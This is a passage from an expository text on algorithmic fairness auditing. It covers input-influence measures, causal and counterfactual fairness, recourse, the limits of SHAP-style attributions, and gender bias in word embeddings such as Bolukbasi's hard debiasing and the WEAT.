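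Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that affect a decision only in combination. For example, if a classifier accepts only people who are both old and rich, changing just the age or just the income of a young person on a low income doesn't alter the result. Datta and colleagues examined the census records of 19,537 people and found that, for more than half of them, no single input had any influence on the outcome. They therefore also randomise sets of inputs and use the Shapley value to combine the results, as SHAP does.

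They used this version to write reports for individuals. The classifier predicted a low income for a man from Vietnam who had large capital gains. He might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was responsible, but his report listed marital status, relationship and education as the main factors against him. The arrest classifier flagged another man even though he had no history of drug use or smoking, and his report showed that race, age and gender had mattered most. If the developer had removed race from the inputs, the report could not have listed it, even if the classifier used proxies for it.

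### Indirect influence and causal methods

In a presentation, Friedler (2023) distinguishes direct from indirect influence. To test for direct influence, an auditor replaces an input with random noise and records how much worse the model performs. To test for indirect influence, the auditor also removes whatever the other inputs reveal about it. At the invented lender, group membership has no direct influence on the score. But if the auditor altered the postcode data so that they carried no information about group membership, the gap between the groups would disappear.

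Causal methods also try to model how people come to have their inputs. Some divide the influence of a protected attribute into a direct part and parts that pass through other inputs. An analyst might draw one path from group to postcode to score and attribute the entire gap of 0.54 to it.

Whether that path is unfair remains a moral question. If people in group B live where they do because landlords turned them away elsewhere, the path carries past discrimination into the score. If they prefer those areas, the objection is weaker. Deck and colleagues add that the causal diagrams rest on strong assumptions that may not hold. They also cite the argument that sex cannot be separated from its supposed effects, because some of those effects are part of what the category means in society.

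Khademi and Honavar (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, applied a causal measure of fairness to the COMPAS data. The measure estimates how a defendant's result would have differed had their race been different, which nobody can observe directly. They found strong evidence of bias against African American defendants, and the estimates held up when they allowed for factors missing from the data. Such a result is more informative than a raw gap between groups, but it still depends on which differences between defendants the analyst adjusts for. Adjusting for prior arrests, for instance, treats those arrests as a fair record of past conduct.

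### Using attributions to reduce bias

Two studies of young offenders in Catalonia compared machine learning models with SAVRY, a structured assessment that professionals use to judge the risk of violence. One of them, *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019), found that among those who did not reoffend, the models wrongly classified foreigners as high-risk at almost twice the rate for Spanish nationals. Unfairness arose even when the training data left out protected attributes.

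The second study, *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (Miron, Tolan and colleagues, 2020), found that the models predicted reoffending better than SAVRY but failed measures of group fairness that SAVRY met. It examined two possible causes: differing base rates, and the influence of protected attributes or inputs correlated with them. Methods that addressed either cause did not guarantee fair outcomes. LIME showed that some of these methods made the models rely less on demographics and criminal history, so a developer who looked only at the LIME results might have thought the problem was solved. The dataset contained only hundreds of cases, so the exact size of any disparity is uncertain.

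Other developers have built attributions into training. Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, worked at the credit-data company Experian. They imagine an outside auditor who tries to explain a model's scores using the protected attribute, and they train the model so that the auditor finds nothing. At each step of training, their software fits a simple auditor model to the current scores:

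score = α + β × Z

Here, Z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and α and β are numbers the software estimates. The SHAP value of Z for each person is β × (Z − average Z). The software adds the squares of these values to the model's training loss as a penalty, weighted by a setting called λ. The finished model does not need anyone's group as an input.

On artificial data with a large built-in disparity, raising λ from 0 to 0.9 reduced β from 0.404 to 0.142 and narrowed the gap in favourable decisions by about 0.35, while accuracy fell by 0.04. On the census data, accuracy fell by about 0.04, to 0.80.

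Their third dataset came from a commercial credit model, and the groups were customers over and under 50. At a λ of 0.7, the gap in favourable decisions was only 0.035. At 0.9 the gap was zero because the penalty had pushed every score above the pass mark of 0.85. The model met demographic parity by giving everyone the favourable decision, which no lender could do in practice.

Hickey and colleagues warn that satisfying the auditor does not in general guarantee statistical fairness. Their method probably works as well as it does because of the auditor they chose. When a model like theirs has group membership as its only input, β is the difference between the groups' mean scores. For the invented lender, the size of β would be 0.54. The method therefore penalises unequal outcomes, expressed in SHAP values. Penalising the lender's own attribution to group membership would have achieved nothing,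 since that attribution is already zero.

### What an attribution cannot predict

An attribution does not predict what would happen if an input changed, even for simple models, though people often read it that way. Suppose a score rises steadily with income, and an applicant has exactly the average income. Her attribution for income is zero, yet earning more would raise her score.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved how serious the problem can be for any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if an input that does not interact with others gets the same attribution it would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's responses as the inputs move gradually from a baseline to the applicant's values.

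The proof constructs models to order. Pick an applicant, an input, any attribution, and any pattern in which the output might respond to small changes in that input. If the class of models is rich enough, as it is for most neural networks, it contains a model with both that attribution and that pattern. Two models can therefore give her the same attribution for income even though a slightly higher income would raise her score in one and lower it in the other. For any test based on attributions alone,

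specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The test's sensitivity is the worst-case chance that it detects a behaviour in a model that has it, and its specificity is the worst-case chance that it clears a model that does not. By these measures, the test does no better than a coin toss.

The theorem does not apply to simple weighted sums like the lender's score, or to an input with only two values, as sex usually has in these datasets. It also concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments with neural networks on eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to an input at all, and whether raising or lowering that input would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only nearby cases sometimes did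 much better on tables of data, but not on images.

They recommend running the model many times on slightly altered inputs and observing the result directly. They calculate that, for ten inputs and a model whose output does not change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would give a test more than a 90% chance of detecting that the model is sensitive to those inputs, with no false alarms. A developer or an auditor with access to the model could feasibly do this, but a rejected applicant could not.

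These results matter less when an auditor decomposes a gap between groups, because the auditor wants to know how outputs differ from an average, which is what SHAP measures. But removing the input with the largest share might not close the gap. The developer would have to retrain the model, and the new model might rely on another proxy.

### Tests on models with known bias

The most direct way to test an attribution method is to apply it to a model whose bias is known. Datta and colleagues planted bias in their classifiers. They assigned ZIP codes to people at random, then made some of the codes discriminatory, so that everyone from the protected group assigned one of those codes was rejected. As the share of discriminatory codes rose, the measured influence of gender rose almost in proportion. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because gender was available as an input.

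Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson examined LIME and three other tools on models trained with the COMPAS data in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (2021). All four tools could identify influential inputs, but none had a feature for highlighting sensitive attributes. For one defendant, LIME attributed the "high risk" label to having more than four prior offences, the length of a jail stay and being 45 or younger. That list would not alert a reader to a possible role for race, even if policing practices had affected the number of recorded offences. They checked only which features each tool had, so their study does not measure how accurately the tools detect bias.

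More recent tests use language models, where the inputs are words. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, found that attribution methods themselves favor particular words and positions in a text. When they compared two models, the one that scored high on one kind of preference scored low on the other. They did not study discrimination, but their finding matters to anyone who does, because a high attribution to a word such as "she" may partly reflect the method or the word's place in the sentence.

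*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested whether attributions could reveal racial bias in hate speech detectors, including detectors that developers had already tried to debias using attributions. Occlusion, which removes a word and records how the output changes, still revealed bias in the debiased models. So did most methods that measure only the size of a word's effect, not its direction. Methods based on attention, the internal weights that determine how much a model draws on each word, became much less reliable on these models, especially when developers had also used attention to debias them. An auditor should therefore find out which attributions a developer trained against and use a different kind.

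## Asking what would have changed the decision

Since attributions do not predict what would happen if an input changed, a more direct approach is to suppose that something about the applicant had been different and work out whether the decision would have been different too. Statements of this kind are called counterfactuals. Researchers use them for three purposes that are easy to confuse:

| Method | Question | Answer for a rejected applicant in group B |
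|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change to her data that would reverse the decision? | A favoured postcode |
| Flip test | Would the decision change if only her group were different? | No |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would the decision have been the same if she had belonged to group A, with everything that group membership affects changed too? | Possibly not, if group affects where people live |

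### The smallest change that reverses a decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people a counterfactual explanation of every automated decision. In its example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because he earned £30,000 a year and would have offered him one if he had earned £45,000. The bank can say this without disclosing its model or understanding how the model works. The EU Court of Justice later suggested a similar form of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

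To find the explanation, software keeps the model fixed and searches for altered data x′ that make this total as small as possible:

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here, x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d is the distance between the real and altered data. The software increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

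d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k, which measures how far people's values typically are from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people vary a lot on that input. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which are easier to understand.

The invented lender has only two yes-or-no inputs, so nobody needs software to find what would have changed its decisions. For all 58 people it rejects in group B and all 40 in group A, the only change that would win approval is a new postcode.

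A counterfactual explanation can sometimes expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. The three white students needed only a different exam score, while the two Black students needed a higher exam score and to be white, so the model's predictions for them depended on race.

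The white students' explanations do not show that race was irrelevant to the predictions about them, because a counterfactual describes only some of what a decision depends on. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, add that software that selects the easiest change might conceal a decision that depended largely on race. A rejected applicant could then believe the outcome had been under her control. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

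### Changing only the group

A flip test changes the protected attribute and keeps every other input the same. The paired résumé tests described earlier are a version in which the investigator changes a name. The invented lender passes this test because group is not one of its inputs.

*FlipTest* (2019) can also be used to detect proxies. It uses optimal transport, which pairs members of two populations so that the total difference within pairs is as small as possible. The auditor looks for pairs that receive different decisions and, according to Deck and colleagues, summarises which inputs differ most within them.

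At the invented lender, this would match 82 people in group B with someone in group A who has the same income and postcode. The other 18 would each be matched with someone who has the same income but a favoured postcode. Those 18 pairs would get different decisions, and the auditor would see that postcode was the only difference. But each pair is still two different people, so the match does not show what would have happened to the applicant in group B if she had belonged to group A.

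### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, try to answer that question. They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group, allowing for all the other differences this would have made. For an applicant in group B with other characteristics x, the condition is

P(D_A = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D_B = 1 | X = x, G = B)

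D_A and D_B are the decisions she would receive as a member of group A and as a member of group B. The same must hold for every x and for people in group A.

Nobody can observe D_A for someone in group B, so the analyst needs a causal model. This is a set of equations that state how each characteristic results from its causes, some of which are hidden. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use what is known about the person to infer her hidden characteristics.
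2. Change her group.
3. Keep the hidden characteristics fixed and recalculate everything that group affects, including the decision.

Suppose each of the lender's applicants has a hidden number, spread evenly from 0 to 100, that represents their luck in finding housing. People in group A live in a favoured postcode if their number is below 60, and people in group B if it is below 42. A rejected applicant in group B must therefore have a number of 42 or more. If she had belonged to group A, she would have lived in a favoured postcode as long as her number was below 60, and the chance of that is 18/58, or 31%. Her actual chance of approval is zero, so the lender fails the test.

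A decision is always counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that group membership does not affect. So if group membership has no effect on income, the lender could meet this standard by approving people on income alone.

Ignoring the protected attribute can make a decision less fair by this standard. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer ignores race, it overcharges people of that race. If it includes race in a simple linear model, it can correct for their taste in cars and charge only for aggression. An insurer that used race this way would fail a flip test, because changing only a driver's race would change the price, but it would be counterfactually fair. The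 invented lender passes the flip test but is not counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on records of 21,790 law students. They assumed that race and sex affected the students' earlier grades, exam scores and first-year grades, so they could not use any of these directly. One model inferred a hidden variable they called knowledge. Another used only the part of the earlier grades and exam scores that race and sex did not predict. The typical error in predicting first-year grades was 0.929 for the first model and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything. A model that left out race and sex but kept the scores had an error of 0.894, and its predictions would still have changed if a student's race had been different.

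The loss of accuracy is small, but the fairness of the predictions depends on the causal model being right. For the invented lender, suppose instead that an applicant's luck as a member of group A would have been unrelated to her luck as a member of group B. This model also puts 60 people from group A and 42 from group B in favoured postcodes, but now a rejected applicant from group B would have had a 60% chance of approval as a member of group A, not 31%. The lender's records cannot show which model is right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, and describe the untestable parts of such models as conjectures.

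### Whether race and sex can be switched

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject the question itself. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, they argue that causal models misrepresent what sex and race are. The models treat sex as a trait that exists on its own and has separate effects, which an analyst can change one at a time.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished when researchers compared applicants to the same department. Women had applied more often to competitive departments. A causal analyst would separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that such patterns, like the association of math with men, are part of what being a man or a woman means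 in society.

They compare this with religion. The practices and beliefs of Catholicism are part of what makes the religion what it is, so being Catholic does not cause them. They also ask what would follow if sex were only a bodily trait, like having attached earlobes. Rejecting people for their earlobes might be irrational or unkind, but it would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

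Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They consider it counterproductive to say that race and sex cannot be causes. In their view, "changing someone's race" is shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For instance, changing the name on a job application changes the race an employer perceives.

This reply works well for a flip test, where the investigator changes something definite. It works less well for counterfactual fairness, because somebody has to decide which specific changes to include. The invented lender fails if they include where a person lives and passes if they leave it out.

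The objection does not clear the lender, though. If living outside the favoured postcodes is part of what it means socially to belong to group B, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have even more reason to say that the postcode rule acts on group membership. They accept that they would still need a moral argument that the rule is wrong. They propose diagrams of the practices and beliefs that make up a social group, but an auditor could not use these to work out how many applicants the lender had treated unfairly.

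### Recourse

Telling a rejected applicant to be younger would be a valid counterfactual explanation, but it would not help her. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore study recourse, which concerns only changes a person can make. For an applicant with data x, they look for the action a that solves this problem:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

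A(x) is the set of actions open to her. It might include paying off a debt but not changing her age or giving up a PhD. For simple weighted-sum models, their software finds the easiest action that would change the decision or proves that none exists. In one test on credit card data, some models left people with no recourse because an input recorded whether they had ever defaulted. A developer could fix this by recording only recent defaults.

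Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles, so a cost of 0.25 means that the applicant must move at least 25 percentiles on some input.

They used this measure to test what happens when a lender's data include too few young people. They trained one model on records of 112,500 people and another on the same records without the 14,380 people under 35, then set both to approve 10% of people. Among young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. The difference was smaller for other ages. Someone who checked only the overall approval rate would have missed the difference.

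Recourse can also differ between men and women when a model does not use sex as an input. Ustun and colleagues found such a difference in a model trained on 1,000 German credit records, even when they compared men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk.

### Measuring unequal recourse

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, argue that recourse should be equally available to different groups. Their worry is that a system could offer one group token recourse while covertly discriminating against it. For example, a lender might tell rejected business owners from one group to double their net worth, and those from another to take a cheap course in money management. They measure the gap as

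recourse gap = |r(rejected people in A) − r(rejected people in B)|

where r is the average distance to the nearest point at which the decision would change. They add a penalty for this gap when training a model.

The invented lender has a recourse gap of zero because everyone it rejects needs the same single change. But the gap doesn't measure how many people need to make that change. An auditor who used the gap alone would miss that the burden, averaged over all applicants, is 0.58 changes per person in group B and 0.40 in group A.

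A decision rule can meet several fairness criteria and still make rejection harder to overturn for one group than another. In *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) describe two groups with the same average income, but incomes in one group are twice as spread out. A bank gives credit cards to everyone with an above-average income, and in this example its predictions are always right. The bank satisfies demographic parity, equal error rates, calibration and even counterfactual fairness, but the average rejected person in the more spread-out group needs twice as large a rise in income to be approved. The bank could equalise the rises needed only by approving everyone or no one, so von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that society subsidise people with low incomes in that group.

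Von Kügelgen and colleagues also criticise Gupta and colleagues for assuming that people can change each input separately. A person who earns more will probably save more too, so she may need a smaller rise in income than her distance from the decision boundary suggests. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead use a causal model to calculate how much effort recourse would take.

They applied this to US census data, using a classifier that predicted income without seeing sex, age or nationality. For 80 people with unfavourable predictions, they calculated how much effort recourse would have taken if each person had belonged to other groups. The average difference in effort was 24.32. The largest was 61.53, for an older woman who was not a US national. Her easiest option was to raise her working week from 25 hours to 92, which had an effort score of 67.0. As an older American man, she could have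 obtained the favourable prediction by going to professional school, which had a score of 5.5.

These figures are hard to take literally. The 67.0 is the number of extra hours, while the 5.5 is mostly the number of steps up a scale of education. Few people would agree that a professional degree takes less effort than working six more hours a week. The example does show that she had no realistic way to succeed under the classifier, but the size of the average gap depends heavily on the units.

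Reducing the gap can lower accuracy. Gupta and colleagues report that their method maintained accuracy, but when von Kügelgen and colleagues tried it on one artificial dataset, the gap fell from 0.96 to 0.04 and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 68.1%. On another, where the true pattern was non-linear, accuracy barely changed.

Newer measures try to describe the disadvantage more fully. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) focuses on the worst-off group and allows for combinations of attributes, such as indigenous women under 30. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) counts only the extra burden on the disadvantaged group, so its measure is zero if recourse is easier for that group. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) examines advice that a decision tree gives to whole subgroups at once.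 Across 4,142 versions of this advice, women had consistently worse recourse than men. Most of the gap arose because the advice failed more often for women, which a measure based only on the effort of successful changes would have missed. A smaller part arose because the changes took women more effort.

### Who chooses the explanation

Many changes can reverse the same decision. A lender might truthfully tell an applicant to earn $5,000 more or to stay in her job for another six months. Which change the distance formula treats as smaller depends on the lender's data. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year of employment might count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for her.

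This gives the lender power over the applicant. For example, the lender could tell her how to qualify for a high-interest loan that increases its profits, without mentioning that different changes would qualify her for a cheaper one.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, so they can choose the one that suits them. This helps, but Barocas and colleagues warn that enough counterfactuals could let someone reconstruct the model, which companies will resist. A lender could instead tailor its advice to each applicant, but it would have to collect private information about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues suggest requiring companies to disclose how they generate explanations, and perhaps to act in the applicant's best interests, as lawyers must for their clients. The disclosure requirement would be much easier to enforce than the duty to act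 in applicants' interests.

Even a well-chosen explanation may leave out something the invented lender's applicant needs to know. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing tools produce one family of sufficient reasons. Such a tool could tell her that a new postcode would be enough to change the decision, but not that a pay rise alone would be useless.

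### Changes that work only on paper

An applicant who follows the advice may still be rejected. Suppose a lender scores both income and length of employment and tells her to earn more. She finds a better-paid job, but starting it resets her length of employment, and the lender rejects her again. Barocas and colleagues note that she may not have known that length of employment mattered. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the other inputs that must not change, or recommending a slightly larger change to leave a margin.

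The model may also change before she reapplies. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) reports a simulation that used Gupta and colleagues' method. At first, people had to increase one input to gain approval, but fifteen rounds later they had to decrease both inputs. Wachter and colleagues propose that a counterfactual explanation should bind the company, so that anyone who makes the recommended change gets the promised decision. This would protect applicants, though a lender might have to honour advice based on a model it no longer trusts.

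Neither remedy helps someone who cannot make the change. The invented lender's advice is in effect to move house, which many people cannot afford and which would not by itself make them better at repaying a loan. If landlords in the favoured postcodes also turn away people from group B, those people will find the advice harder to follow. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) studied such personal limits using partly artificial loan data. Even limits assigned at random could widen the existing gap in recourse between men and women, and the effects on combinations of groups were strongest when the limits were linked to demographic characteristics.

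## Gender bias in word embeddings

Outcome audits, feature attributions and counterfactuals all begin with decisions about people, but an auditor can also look for bias in how a system represents its inputs. The best-known research of this kind concerns word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from how words occur together in text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found gender stereotypes in a popular embedding. They traced much of the bias to a single direction in the space of numbers and proposed a way to remove it.

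Their method counts as an explanation because it locates bias inside a representation before any system has made a decision. The researchers could measure how strongly each word was associated with one gender, even though an embedding has no applicants and an auditor therefore cannot check it for demographic parity or equal error rates.

Language models have since largely replaced these embeddings, but later methods for erasing bias inside language models built on these results.

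### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of typically 300 numbers. Software learns these numbers from a large collection of text, for instance by counting which words occur within ten words of each other. Words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

Researchers usually scale every vector to length 1. They then measure the similarity of two words, w and v, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

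w · v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Differences between vectors can also be meaningful. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". A program can therefore solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to x" by calculating king − man + woman and finding the word nearest the result. The same method gives "Japan" for "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to x".

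Bolukbasi and colleagues studied an embedding of 3 million words and phrases, which the program word2vec had learned from Google News articles. Vector arithmetic on the embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker" and "father is to doctor as mother is to x" with "nurse".

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" describes the risk of building a gender-biased word embedding into other software. Suppose someone searches for a computer science student at a university, and two students' web pages differ only in the names John and Mary. If the embedding places computing terms closer to men's names, a search engine using it could rank John's page higher.

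Counting word pairs would have been an unreliable way to find these stereotypes. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse" because writers tend to leave out what they expect readers to assume, so a simple count would suggest that nursing is a male occupation. The embedding places "nurse" closer to female words because it also draws on the other words that appear around it.

### The gender direction

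The difference between any single pair of words, such as "she" and "he", is an unreliable estimate of a gender direction. "Man", for example, can also be a verb, an exclamation or a word for people in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John.

They subtracted the male word from the female word in each pair and took the top principal component of the ten differences. This is the direction with which the differences line up best. If x_i and y_i are the female and male words in pair i, it is the vector g of length 1 that makes this total as large as possible:

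Σ [g · (x_i − y_i)]²

The top component accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences, far more than the next one. Ten random vectors have no component that stands out this way. The researchers concluded that a single direction captured most of what the pairs had in common, although their method also works with several directions.

The position of a word with vector w along the gender direction g is the dot product w · g. In the Google News embedding, the occupations closest to "she" included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those closest to "he" included maestro, skipper and philosopher.

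The researchers then compared these positions with people's opinions. Ten US crowd workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions on the she–he axis. This is a moderate correlation, so the workers and the embedding must have disagreed about many occupations. The positions correlated more strongly, at 0.81, with those in an embedding that another program, GloVe, had learned from web pages, so the stereotypes were not peculiar to Google News or word2vec.

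### Direct and indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished two kinds of bias. Direct bias is an association between gender and a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse". They measured it as

direct bias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

N is the set of words that should be neutral, |N| is the number of words in it, and the sum runs over all of them. The number c sets how strict the measure is. When c is 0, even the smallest overlap with the gender direction counts fully, while at 1 a word counts in proportion to its overlap. With c at 1, the direct bias of 327 occupation words was 0.08.

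Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that arises from gender. In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. To measure this, the researchers split each vector w into a part along the gender direction, w_g = (w · g)g, and the remainder, w_⊥. The gender share of the similarity between w and v is

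β(w, v) = [w · v − (w_⊥ · v_⊥)/(‖w_⊥‖ × ‖v_⊥‖)] / (w · v)

The double bars mean the length of a vector. β is the change in the two words' similarity after removing the gender direction, as a share of their original similarity. If the similarity fell from 0.30 to 0.10, for example, β would be 67%.

That was the value for "receptionist" and "softball". For "waitress" and "softball" it was 35%, and for "pitcher" and "softball" it was −1%, as expected, since softball teams have pitchers. The measure resembles a feature attribution, with the gender direction in place of an input. It assumes that this direction captures everything about gender, so it treats any gender association outside that direction as something else.

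### Neutralize, equalize and soften

Removing bias first requires deciding which words should be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for terms such as "female" and "husband", and chose 218 words they considered gendered by definition. A classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million entries, and they treated the rest as neutral. They acknowledge that such choices are partly subjective. For instance, the embedding has only one vector for "nursing", which is neutral when it means the profession but gendered when it means nursing a baby.

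Their main method, hard debiasing, then has two steps:

1. Neutralize. Remove the gender part of every neutral word and rescale what is left to length 1.
2. Equalize. Take a pair such as "she" and "he", average the two vectors, and remove the gender part of the average to get a vector ν. Replace one word with ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × g and the other with ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × g.

After the second step, the two words in a pair differ only in gender, by equal amounts in opposite directions. An invented example with two numbers per word, the first of which is gender, shows the effect:

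| | Before | After neutralizing | After equalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| she | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.71, 0.70) |
| he | (−0.80, 0.60) | (−0.80, 0.60) | (−0.71, 0.70) |
| Similarity of nurse and she | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Similarity of nurse and he | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Neutralizing sets the first number for "nurse" to zero, but "nurse" is still closer to "she", because "she" and "he" also differ in their second number. Equalizing removes that difference. The average of the original "she" and "he" is (−0.10, 0.70), so ν is (0, 0.70), and √(1 − 0.49) is about 0.71.

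Real pairs also differ in this way. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gender direction doesn't account for the whole difference. After both steps, "babysit" is equally close to the two words.

Equalizing can remove useful distinctions. Lawyers speak of grandfathering a regulation, which means exempting existing cases from it, but nobody grandmothers one. For uses where this matters, the researchers offered a gentler method called soften, or soft debiasing. It applies one transformation, T, to every vector in the embedding, and chooses T to make this total as small as possible:

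‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ × ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W contains the vectors of all the words, N those of the neutral words, and B the gender direction. The first term measures how much the similarities between words have changed, and the second measures how much gender remains in the neutral words. A larger λ puts more weight on removing gender. The researchers set λ to 0.2.

### How well the debiasing worked

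To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program search the embedding for pairs of words that differ in the way "she" and "he" do. It gave each pair of words, x and y, the score

cos(she − he, x − y)

and ignored pairs whose vectors were too far apart to be related. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. Most of the workers considered 19% of the pairs stereotyped, among them sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. After hard debiasing, the figure was 6%. Appropriate pairs such as queen–king remained, and "he is to doctor as she is to x" now gave "physician" instead of "nurse". Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes.

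Hard debiasing left the embedding about as useful as before. On two standard tests of whether related words have similar vectors, the scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1. On a test of ordinary analogies, the score stayed at 57.0.

The drop from 19% to 6% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method largely guarantees it. After hard debiasing, "she" and "he" differ only along the gender direction, and two neutral words do not differ along it. Any pair of neutral words therefore scores zero and cannot reach the top 150. The nine stereotyped pairs that remained, such as hostess–bartender and ballerina–dancer, all contain a word from the list of gendered words that the method does not neutralize. The test could not detect stereotypes that survived in another form.

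The researchers had less to report about indirect bias, since nobody knows how similar two words would be without it. In one encouraging example, hard debiasing removed "receptionist" from the five occupations most closely associated with softball and added "infielder" and "major leaguer". They concluded that developers could use the new embedding without amplifying gender bias, but they did not test it in an application.

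### The word-embedding association test

At about the same time, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan developed a way to measure bias without finding a direction first. Their 2017 paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment in which people sort words into categories as quickly as they can. People are usually faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association.

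The word-embedding association test (WEAT) uses similarity between vectors in place of speed. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, the association is

s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

In the invented example, if A contains only "she" and B only "he", the association of "nurse" is 0.936 − 0.352, or about 0.58, and hard debiasing reduces it to zero.

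The test compares two sets of target words, X and Y:

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over both sets

The largest possible effect size is 2. To check whether chance could explain a result, the researchers shuffled the target words between X and Y and counted how often the resulting difference was at least as large as the original one.

They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, so they could not pick words that would favour a particular result. In an embedding that GloVe had learned from 840 billion words of web text, they reproduced every human association they tested. These were some of the results:

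| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 |
| Men's names, women's names | Career, family | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.24 |

In each row, the first target is more closely associated with the first attribute. The effect sizes are not comparable with those from experiments on people, because the test measures variation among words rather than among people. The human study of careers and family had a smaller effect size, 0.72, but this does not mean that the embedding was more sexist than the participants.

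Caliskan and colleagues also found that the embedding's gender associations for 50 occupation words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. Some of what looks like prejudice is therefore accurate information about the labour market. In Fahimi and colleagues' terms, this would be societal bias, since the data correctly describe an unequal society. A historian might want to keep the information, while an employer screening résumés should not use it to judge an individual woman. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

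The results about names are harder to defend as useful information. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), describes a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word is. A review that mentioned a European American name would get a higher rating than the same review with an African American name.

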